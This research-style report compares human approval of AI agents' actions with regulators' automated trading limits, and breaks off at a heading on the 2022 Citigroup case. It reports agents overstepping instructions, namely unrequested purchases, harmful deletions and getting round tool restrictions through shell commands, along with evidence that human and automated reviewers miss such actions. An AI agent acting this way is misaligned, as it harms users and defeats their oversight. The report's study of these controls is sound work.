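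The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback raised detection, and they also produced more false alarms. Planted targets helped students find rare letters in the study by Becker and colleagues, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them into a screening task did not improve detection over having each case screened twice. A trading firm might therefore get as much from a second approver as from planted orders, but a private investor usually has no second approver.

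### Purchases, payments and financial advice

No published experiment appears to have tested people who approve an AI agent's trades. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) examined whether trading agents followed declared risk rules, mostly in simulated trades. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested people on related decisions about money.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually let through 40% of these extras. About a third approved each of two unrequested purchases, a $12 insurance policy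 and a $25 airport lounge pass.

Fatigue and rarity are poor explanations for these approvals, because the session had only 18 prompts and more than a third of them were extras. People spent about eight seconds on each. Participants may have approved the extras because they looked helpful, and some may have wanted the insurance, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. No real money was at stake, which makes a $25 purchase easy to approve.

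Yan also tested two ways of asking less often. In one, a model let eight routine actions through and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven extras. These users approved 46% of the extras, so cutting the number of prompts did not improve their judgement. Fewer prompts might help in a longer session, since 18 prompts are too few to tire many people.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. For spending money, 31 of 35 people chose "ask". When the agent asked, 19 of those 31 approved the insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass. The share of extras this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action individually. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded. People in all three groups reported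 feeling in control, so an investor's sense of control is weak evidence of how well they are checking the agent.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, more detailed prompts reduced unsafe approvals but did not eliminate them. The 80 volunteers each judged only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, from email, document and purchasing tasks. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 33% when the prompt showed the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps, and 24% when it also explained the combined effect of those steps. With 20 people per version, the drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance. As the prompts became more detailed, approval of safe requests fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

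Some evidence is more favourable to human oversight. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as a shop that slips an extra item into the cart. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of an agent doing eight others, which they could stop. In 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in 4 tasks and less often in 2. Everyone overseeing the agent avoided the extra item, compared with 70% of those shopping alone. When the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, people almost always checked.

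These sessions lasted about an hour, and each person oversaw only a few tasks, which is much more like overseeing an agent that buys something once a week than one that trades all day. The study also used the most robust of six agents. It compared people overseeing the agent with people working alone, not with the agent working alone, so some of the gain may have come from the agent. Oversight also narrowed people's attention, and several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said, "I did not even see other ones."

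In one experiment, people followed AI investment advice only in part. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI-suggested portfolio and could revise their own. Their final choices differed by only 37% as much as the two suggestions did. Of the 81% who revised, nearly all moved towards the suggestion, but on average only about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

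This result is encouraging about human judgement, but the participants chose a portfolio before they saw the advice. An approval prompt shows the agent's proposal first, and the user can only accept or reject it. The experiment does not show how independent the participants would remain under those conditions. For large decisions, it does suggest asking investors what they would do before showing them the agent's proposal.

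People can also judge individual investments poorly even without a stream of prompts to approve. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), people acting as advisers endorsed 13–14% of high-risk fraudulent investments, while AI models endorsed almost none. The models also endorsed fewer low-risk investments, 44% compared with 78% for people. An investor who used such a model to approve investments would avoid more frauds but also miss some reasonable opportunities.

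*The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found in laboratory experiments that fraud warnings slowed people down, most of all when the risk was medium. This suggests that the warnings interrupted a habit, but not that people made the right decision. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) used a simulation instead of people. When simulated shoppers ignored the AI's recommendation 10–20% of the time and picked the best product themselves, the harm from manipulated recommendations fell by only 9–20%.

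### Investors with their own money at risk

Unlike the coding testers, an investor can lose money by approving a bad order. Experiments on rare targets suggest that stakes improve detection, but only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal, but rarity still affected detection more than reward did. Investors also have a financial reason to approve orders quickly, because rejecting a good order or taking too long over it can lose them a profit.

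Investors also know what they already own and why they wanted to trade, which a hired tester does not. This should help them notice an order for the wrong company. But a wrong order rarely looks as alarming as a command to delete a computer's files, and it may differ from the right one by a single digit. Professional traders have more expertise, but radiologists and airport screeners missed rare targets despite theirs.

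The people who give an agent access to their money may also differ from those who join experiments. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions while extracting emissions data from company reports. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age or other demographic traits did. Investors who choose to trade through an agent probably have unusual attitudes to AI, so a catch rate measured on the general public may be wrong for them.

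The experiments therefore give good reason to expect that investors will approve some harmful orders, but they don't establish what share investors would catch. If investors caught harmful orders at the testers' rate of 13.6%, about 1.7 of the 2 harmful orders in the 400-order example would pass each day. To let through only two a month, as in the best case considered there, an investor would need a catch rate about seven times the testers'. Personal stakes might improve the rate that much, but no experiment has shown this.

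Brokers could measure how many harmful orders investors approve by using planted orders of the kind described earlier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less demanding test for financial firms, in which a firm's claim that a person approves an agent's important actions would fail if the approval logs showed reflexive acceptance. That test would not show how many harmful orders a slower, more careful investor approves.

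## Usage records and incident reports from deployed agents

In ordinary use, programmers accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to a figure from early 2026 in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users approved requests without checking them, because most requests may have been fine. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they were willing to say no.

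Rejections also fell from 7% to 3% of prompts, while a growing share of users wrote rules that let some commands run without a prompt. If those rules covered the most routine commands, a larger share of the remaining prompts should have deserved rejection, so the fall may mean that users reviewed prompts less carefully. However, the models improved and the user base grew quickly over the same months, and Anthropic does not explain the change.

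### Why users reject plans more often than actions

A plan, written before work starts, outlines what the agent intends to do. A trading agent's plan might be "sell the technology fund and spread the money over three bond funds this month". A permission prompt covers only one step of the plan.

Users may scrutinise plans more than permission prompts because plans concern decisions they still make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model attributed each decision to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts therefore concern decisions that users have mostly left to the agent. Prompts can also be far more frequent than plans, since each user instruction led to about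 ten actions on average.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. An investor might likewise study the portfolio an agent has built but overlook the cash transfer that paid for it.

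Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and they lose little by doing so before the work has begun. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, but it is not evidence that they would notice one harmful step in a long plan. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

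### What programmers say they check

Programmers say they pay more attention to some permission prompts than others. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, combined 18 interviews with a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, with some overlap between the groups. About three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they had not expected. A third said they had become less careful over time.

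Of them, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. If investors behave the same way, they will look harder at a large or unfamiliar order than at a twentieth routine purchase. That scrutiny helps only if the approval prompt shows what is unusual about the order. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something the interviewee didn't expect.

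These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are. Knowing the dangers does not seem to ensure careful review either. Wu and colleagues found that developers who were aware of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, so the finding does not show that awareness makes people careless.

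*Let the Agent Do It?* also warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as lasting preferences. If a trading app raised an agent's spending limit after fifty approvals in a row, it might be relying on approvals the user gave out of tiredness.

### How users remove the gate

According to Anthropic's August figures, 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

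About half of the users (49.5%) had written their own rule allowing certain shell commands, and this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% allowed any shell command, but another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad in practice, though it looks narrower, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A trader could likewise approve more than they realize by clicking "don't ask again" for buy orders after ten purchases of $250, since the click also covers a purchase of $25,000 unless the software caps the amount.

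Removing prompts is not always reckless. The 62% includes anyone who has done it even once, and some of the sessions without prompts may have run in a sandbox. In the practitioner survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment. Still, the figures show a weakness of approval gates that experiments on attentiveness cannot measure. The person a gate is meant to protect can usually switch it off, which a trader cannot do with a hard block.

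Anthropic has since made the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, starting 14 August. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

### Watching and interrupting instead

Experienced users may be replacing approval of each action with interrupting the agent when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have completed. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

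Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but watch the agent and intervene when necessary. It therefore advises against rules that require a human to approve every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better oversight, though. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer reject requests, so some interruptions may just replace rejections. Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. The most common reason, supplying missing technical context or a correction, accounted for 32%, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also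 have been more comfortable with autonomy from the start than those who gave up.

Independent logs show fewer interruptions but frequent correction afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished on about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure.

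Users pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code as in other sessions. Yet an automated scanner found that code from these mostly agent-written sessions introduced 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code from sessions where humans wrote everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the users' corrections may still have been useful, but the comparison shows that counting interventions is a poor way to measure what they catch.

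Interrupting an agent works better when its trading is spread over time. If it is building a large position over several days, an investor can stop it after the third suspicious order, but the investor has no time to interrupt a single market order.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Approval and interruption rates don't measure how much harm gets through. Anthropic examined this more directly by comparing manually approved sessions with sessions under its automated reviewer. It used only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and that came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 both on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for it.

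At a severity of 7 or more, which includes deleting rows from a company's live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated reviewer. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 10. If the safety systems flagged 159 manually approved sessions and 417 automatically reviewed ones, including the harmful ones, the seriously harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

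Users had also chosen their own mode, since automated review was still optional. Those who chose automated review may have had safer projects or given clearer instructions. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic does not say how often human graders agreed with it. In a "manually approved" session, one of the user's own rules may have let a harmful action through without a prompt. The 6.3% therefore describes manual approval as people set it up, and does not measure how often they misjudge a request in front of them.

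The gap is also much smaller in the flagged sessions, where the ratio is about 2.6, than in the experiment with paid testers, who missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated reviewer. Differences in the users or in the flagging could explain this, but the automated reviewer may also be worse at recognising real mistakes than blatant planted ones. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic called switching to the automated reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand.

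### Reports of damaged files

Public incident reports suggest that human review fails more often because the user was not reviewing at all than because the prompt was unclear. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest were demonstrations of attacks or flaws that had not yet caused any.

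Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, so no one reviewed them. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For instance, one agent asked to run a Python setup script. The command looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. Better prompts could help in cases like this, but not in the 80 where actions were approved automatically.

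Automatic safeguards did no better. Failures in the software around the model, including its permission rules and filters, contributed to 218 reports. In 77 of them, the agent got around a restriction on one tool by using shell commands. Filters that looked for forbidden commands also failed often, because many different commands can delete a file. Zhong and colleagues conclude that controls should act on a command's effect rather than its wording. A broker's cap on order value comes closer to this standard, because rewording a $25,000 order does not change its value. But an agent that also has a payment card could spend the money outside the broker's control.

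Counts from the 290 reports cannot show how often agents cause damage or which safeguard is safer, because nobody knows how many sessions were uneventful or how many accidents were prevented. An agent also did much of the labelling, using categories that the researchers had developed by hand on 100 reports and then checked.

Some coding mistakes have close equivalents in trading. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. An agent that chose a stock the same way could sell shares in the wrong company.

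### From code to money

Records of agents that handle money are much scarcer. In a sample of almost a million agent actions from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, software engineering accounted for nearly half and finance for no more than a few percent. One group of actions consisted of agents autonomously trading cryptocurrency for profit. It scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest in the sample, but Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real.

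Investors may be slower than programmers to give up approval. Anthropic suggests that trust in agents could develop more slowly in finance because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while checking a financial decision may take far more effort. People outside the software industry also seem reluctant to give blanket permission. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote standing rules chose "allow" for only 10 of 140 rules. Those who approved each action individually also distinguished between requests, with 30 of 34 accepting an unrequested phone call to the airport and about a third accepting the unrequested purchases. However, they supervised one simulated day, while Claude Code users had months to tire of the prompts.

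Trust could also grow for bad reasons. An investor who cannot easily check an agent's decisions may judge the agent by its recent profits, and in a rising market almost any agent will look competent. The delay from approving each action gives investors another reason to turn the prompts off.

If investors do adopt programmers' habits, those habits will protect them less. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, only 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into the versions users saved, and users discarded most of the rest. A programmer can approve an edit carelessly and still remove it later. But in 40% of the file-damage reports where the outcome was known, the user could not fully undo the loss.

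Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and in over half of the answers, developers asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. An executed trade cannot be reversed, so an investor has to rely on seeing what the agent does and limiting how much it can lose.

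## The automated limits regulators require of trading firms

US exchanges accept orders only from member brokers, so other traders have to go through one. By 2010, some brokers were letting clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's identification code without going through the broker's systems. When nobody checked the orders first, traders called this unfiltered or "naked" access. By one estimate, it accounted for 38% of daily US share trading. The broker was legally responsible for every such order but might not know it existed, and some brokers took their clients' word that the clients had controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2010), ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check electronic orders automatically before sending them to a market.

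### Why the SEC wanted automatic checks

The main reason was speed. According to the SEC, a trading algorithm could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and kept ordering 300 shares at about $20 each, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Erroneous orders had already disrupted markets. In September 2008, a large number of them from a single firm sent Google's share price down by as much as 93% near the end of the day, and many trades had to be cancelled.

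A human approver could not keep up with such an algorithm. Reading 120,000 orders would take 100 hours even at three seconds each, the time for a quick glance in the 400-order example. Requiring approval for each order would stop the runaway algorithm, but only by making trading at that speed impossible.

Speed matters less for an agent that places a few orders a day, but the SEC also considered mistakes that don't depend on speed. In its example, a trader means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on order value that allowed the intended order would also allow the mistaken one. A check that compares the order's price with the market price would reject it.

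The SEC's rule requires two kinds of financial limit. The first is a credit limit for each customer, or a capital limit when the broker trades for itself. The broker adds up the orders and rejects any that would take the total over the limit. One commenter wanted brokers to count only executed orders, but the SEC refused because losses can build up too quickly. Suppose a customer with a $10,000 limit places twenty $1,000 orders within a second. A broker that counts orders as they arrive rejects the last ten, but one that waits for executions may let all twenty reach the market.

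Counting every pending order in full can overstate a firm's exposure if it places many orders but few execute. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount pending orders by their likelihood of execution, provided they keep checking the models they use to estimate it. A discount based on calm days could be too large in a crash, when many more of the orders may execute at once.

The second kind of limit is meant to catch mistakes. Brokers must reject orders that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Some firms complained that duplicates are hard to define, since a trader may want to buy 100 shares twice. The SEC replied that brokers could consider a customer's usual trading pattern.

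Brokers must also block orders for securities that a customer may not trade. A similar check could help with agents, because limits on size and price cannot detect an order for the wrong company. If a user restricted an agent to five named funds, the software could reject an order for anything else, but it would still accept an order in which the agent confused two of the five.

Human checks can satisfy the rule only if no electronic system touches an order before it executes, according to SEC staff in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). Their example is a broker on the exchange floor who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person. Once someone enters an order into a trading system, the checks must be automatic, so they must be automatic for an AI agent's order, which is electronic from the start.

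### Who controls the limits

The SEC requires brokers to keep the financial limits under their "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy the software, but only from a supplier independent of the customer. Only the broker's own staff may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The SEC reasoned that if customers controlled the limits, they would be policing themselves. A broker may let another registered broker run some of the regulatory checks if that firm knows the end customer better, but the broker that delegates the checks remains responsible for them.

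Claude Code's users, by contrast, could switch off the prompts that protected them. A spending cap in an agent's app has the same weakness if the user or the agent can change it.

The rule does not set dollar amounts. SEC staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits its exposure and how it keeps checking that the threshold is still appropriate. The broker must review whether its controls work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the review took place and that the controls comply with the rule.

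Several firms called the certificate unnecessary, and one argued that a chief executive is unlikely to be a specialist in computerised controls. The SEC expected specialists to do most of the work and the chief executive to spend about five hours a year on it. The certificate makes a senior person answerable for the controls, but it is weak evidence that the controls work.

### The five EU controls

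EU law is more specific about the checks themselves. Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, lists five controls. ESMA expects firms to apply all five to every instrument they trade by algorithm. A firm that leaves one out must explain in its annual self-assessment why the control is irrelevant or how another control already serves the same purpose. Firms set their own limits, so the numbers in the following examples are illustrative.

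A price collar rejects an order priced too far from a reference price, such as the last trade. If XYZ last traded at $10 and the collar is 5%, the system rejects an order to buy at $10.60. This stops errors such as a misplaced decimal point. Firms must also apply collars over a period of time, because a series of orders can move the price far in small steps. If an algorithm starts at $10 and buys three times, each time paying 4% more than the last trade, every order is within the 5% collar, but the third costs $11.25 a share.

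A maximum order value caps price multiplied by quantity. Suppose a user wants $5,000 of a stock that costs $50 a share, and the agent enters 5,000 as the number of shares. The order is worth $250,000, and a $20,000 cap blocks it.

A maximum order volume caps the number of shares or contracts in an order and matters most for cheap securities. An order for 100,000 shares at $0.10 each is worth only $10,000, so it passes the $20,000 cap, but a volume cap of 10,000 shares blocks it. If only 40,000 of those shares normally trade in a day, the order could have driven the price up sharply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 oversight report, therefore recommends that firms consider checking orders against a stock's average daily volume.

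A maximum message limit caps how many instructions a firm sends to place, change or cancel orders. An algorithm caught in a loop might change the price of one $250 order 500 times a second. No single instruction is too large, and the order may never trade, but the traffic can strain the exchange's systems. A limit of 50 messages a second would hold back the other 450.

The fifth control, the execution throttle, counts how many times a strategy has run. After a set number, it disables the trading system until a designated staff member turns it back on. Suppose an agent buys $250 of a fund whenever the price is below $20, and a faulty data feed keeps showing $19. Each order looks normal, so the other controls may let them all through. A throttle set at ten stops the agent after it has spent $2,500.

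The throttle resembles an approval gate because a human must decide whether trading continues, but it requires far fewer decisions. With a throttle of 50, the agent that proposes 400 orders a day would need at most eight decisions instead of 400. If each order were limited to $1,000, the agent could spend at most $50,000 between decisions. The person would also have a specific question to investigate, namely why the strategy has run 50 times, though a tired person could still turn the strategy back on without finding out.

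Large orders usually reach the market in pieces, and ESMA considers checking only the pieces inadequate. Suppose a trader enters 100,000 shares instead of 10,000, and software splits the order into 1,000 child orders of 100 shares. Each child order is small enough to pass, but a check on the original 100,000-share parent order would catch the mistake.

An algorithm might also lose count, as happened at Knight Capital in 2012, and keep buying after it has reached the intended 10,000 shares. Only the running total of child orders reveals this fault, because the parent order was correct and each child order is small.

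### Monitoring, kill functions and trading halts

RTS 6 also requires firms to have two parties monitor each algorithm in real time: the trader in charge of it and a risk function that does not report to that trader. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. In that time, the faulty algorithm in the SEC's example would place 5,000 orders worth $30 million. Monitoring at this speed is therefore useful mainly when limits have already capped the damage.

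ESMA does not count the head of a trading desk as independent, because the desk's traders work for that person. It also excludes the IT department, which lacks the power and tools to challenge a trader. A private investor who watches an agent fills only the trader's role.

If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately with a kill function. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest.

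Stopping an algorithm can create risks. If it has bought shares and is about to sell futures as a hedge, cancelling the futures order leaves the firm exposed. The European Commission therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage the remaining orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. A user who switches off an agent halfway through rearranging a portfolio faces the same problem, and may not know which steps the agent had finished.

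The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have their own controls, including price collars, caps on order value and volume, and limits on how many orders each member sends per second. Exchanges must also be able to suspend a member and, in certain circumstances, cancel its unexecuted orders. ESMA still tells firms not to rely solely on the exchange's checks. An exchange that receives a $50,000 order has no reason to know that the firm meant to spend $5,000.

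Exchanges must also be able to halt or constrain trading automatically when prices become too volatile. These mechanisms, often called circuit breakers, operate throughout the trading day, but exchange staff need procedures for overriding the settings when that would keep trading orderly. PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers* reports that ESMA has sent the Commission revised standards with more detailed guidance on setting circuit breakers. The factors to consider include volatility, how easily an instrument trades and how many orders are waiting at each price (the depth of the order book).

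A trading halt protects the market more than the person who made the mistake. An agent could lose a user's entire $5,000 on a heavily traded stock without noticeably moving the stock's price, so the exchange would have no reason to halt trading.

### When a trader authorises every order

ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer set any of the order's parameters, even if a trader must authorise the order before it goes to an exchange. Some firms require this authorisation and may argue that it takes them outside the rules on algorithmic trading. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either.

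ESMA's position is directly relevant to approval gates, but it is a legal interpretation, and ESMA cites no evidence on how carefully traders read what they authorise. ESMA reasons that the risk comes from the parameters the computer chose and remains after someone approves the order. Human involvement still makes some legal difference, since RTS 6 exempts algorithms that only make investment decisions from its testing requirements if humans carry out the resulting orders by non-automated means.

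ESMA reads the rules as requiring hard blocks, while soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended. An approval prompt works like a soft block, so it could supplement the mandatory limits but could not replace them. ESMA wants firms to write hard limits into the algorithm's code where possible, so that the algorithm cannot produce an order above them. A trader may not override a hard limit without a prior review of that limit, even if someone else consents.

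ESMA recommends that a soft block take some effort to override and that its warning also reach the staff who monitor trading. Repeated warnings should lead those staff to check for unusual activity. A private user who taps through ten prompts in a row may have nobody else monitoring the approvals.

FINRA goes further in its list of effective practices, suggesting that staff who release an order after a soft block write down what they found and why they released it, and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. This would make rubber-stamping easier to detect, but it takes time, so a firm could hardly do it for every order.

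### The decisions left to humans

Humans check few individual orders under these rules, but they make the decisions that the automatic checks depend on. Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm before it trades. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments and exchanges the algorithm uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. The Commission's explanation of the rules calls for cautious limits at first, with closer monitoring than usual.

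ESMA expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits together. Traders know which orders are normal in a market, risk staff know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know the legal constraints. Traders working alone might set a cap so high that it never blocks their orders.

The European Commission's RTS 6 also allows a firm to release an order that an automatic check has blocked, but only for that specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function has to verify the order, and a designated person has to authorise it.

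These reviewers should see few orders, and they know that each has already broken a limit. They may therefore do better than someone who has to review every order, just as the players who expected threats in scalex.dev's game caught far more than Anthropic's unsuspecting testers. But the regulation includes no figures on how often reviewers reject these orders, and reviewers may face pressure to release an order before the price moves.

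A private investor can copy the procedure only in part, because the person who sets the limit is usually also the one who wants the trade and would approve the exception. Waiting a day before raising a cap would at least put time between wanting the trade and approving the exception. A broker that controlled the cap could do more, because it has no personal attachment to the trade.

Humans also have to decide when an algorithm has changed enough to need new tests. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside supplier. It warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Agents built on commercial language models are especially exposed to untested changes, because the developer may update the model without the user doing anything. A $1,000 cap still stops a $25,000 order after such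 an update, but a throttle based on the old model's behavior may no longer suit the new one.

### Setting and testing the limits

How useful a limit is depends on where it is set. Suppose the largest of a trader's last 1,000 legitimate orders was worth $4,000. A cap of $5,000 or $100,000 would have blocked none of them, but the higher cap would allow a mistaken order twenty times as large. A cap of $2,000 would reduce the possible loss further, but it might block so many legitimate orders that the trader asks for exceptions every day.

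ESMA expects firms to use quantitative data and to document how they choose their limits. Firms should consider the type of trading, the instrument's price and liquidity, their tolerance for risk, and the full range of signals their algorithms may act on, including signals from generative AI. This is difficult because a model that has never proposed a $50,000 order may still propose one tomorrow. Firms can deal with this by basing the cap on what the account can afford to lose, and using past orders only to estimate how often the cap will block an order.

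ESMA also tells firms to count how often each limit triggers and to use the counts when they review the limit. Like approval rates, these counts can be read in more than one way. If a limit never triggers, the trader may have made no mistakes, or the limit may be too loose. If it triggers 200 times a month, it may be stopping a faulty algorithm or blocking good orders, and someone has to examine the blocked orders to find out which.

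It is easier to test whether an automated limit will stop a bad order than whether a person will. For example, a firm can send a $25,000 order through a test system and see whether a $20,000 cap blocks it. ESMA requires such tests before a firm deploys its controls, after major changes to the software that runs them, and after any event that suggests they may not work as designed. Unlike a person, a simple cap does not tire or learn to recognise test orders, so a pass is good evidence that it will stop the next order like that one. The test provides no evidence about orders that reach the market by another route.

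### What supervisors found

ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a mistaken Citigroup order set off the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but firms did not always set or manage them well. Their practices often differed, and ESMA described them as "not always robust". ESMA responded with the 2026 briefing, which is guidance and does not bind firms or national regulators.

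FINRA reports that some US brokers set credit limits or checks for erroneous orders at levels that were unreasonable for their business, or could not show why they had chosen those levels. Others left certain order types out of their price controls, including some with aggressive prices, so those orders could reach the market at prices the controls would have rejected.

Some firms also lacked adequate procedures for approving temporary changes to credit limits during the day, recording the reasons, or restoring the earlier limits. If a broker raises a customer's limit from $1 million to $5 million for one large trade and forgets to lower it, the next mistake can be five times as large. A private user who raises an agent's spending cap for one purchase could easily forget too, so the app should lower it again automatically.

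FINRA also found firms that relied too heavily on several separate control systems without considering their combined effect. Under the SEC's rule, a broker that gives a customer access to five exchanges and a total limit of $1 million can set a limit of $200,000 at each exchange. If it set $1 million at each, the customer could place $5 million in orders without breaking any limit. An agent with a brokerage account, a payment card and a crypto wallet poses the same problem, because none of the three providers sees the total.

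FINRA reports that some firms used controls supplied by an exchange or software vendor without understanding how they worked, and that others let the exchange choose their limits. It does not say how many firms had each fault.

The UK has its own version of RTS 6, and its financial regulator, the FCA, found similar variation. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money. *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, says most of the ten firms understood their obligations well, but their compliance varied significantly, with shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) says the regulator used attestations, or formal assurances, with two firms to make sure they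 made progress.

These reviews measure how well firms follow the rules, not how many harmful orders the rules stop. The SEC did not estimate that number either when it adopted its rule. It estimated that each broker would spend about $51,000 to develop or substantially upgrade a control system and $47,300 a year to maintain it, though some firms expected to pay a vendor more than $1 million a year. It assessed the benefits through reasoning and past incidents, and concluded that the rule "should" reduce risk.

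The case for the simplest limits is strong, because a working $20,000 cap will block a $250,000 order. It is much less clear how much the rules reduced losses overall. The SEC believed that most brokers already had some pre-trade controls, so even if errors fell after 2011, that would not show that the rule was the cause. The rule also did not prevent Knight Capital's trading system from running out of control in August 2012, more than a year after the rule took effect.

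## Case reports: Citigroup in 2022 and Knight Capital in 2012

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London confirmed a mistaken order by hand, and automatic limits checked it both before and after the trader's final click. Two UK regulators investigated and published detailed timelines that show how each safeguard handled the order. At Knight Capital in 2012, by contrast, the mistake arose in software, after the last point at which a person might have approved anything.

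### How a $58 million sale became a $444 billion one

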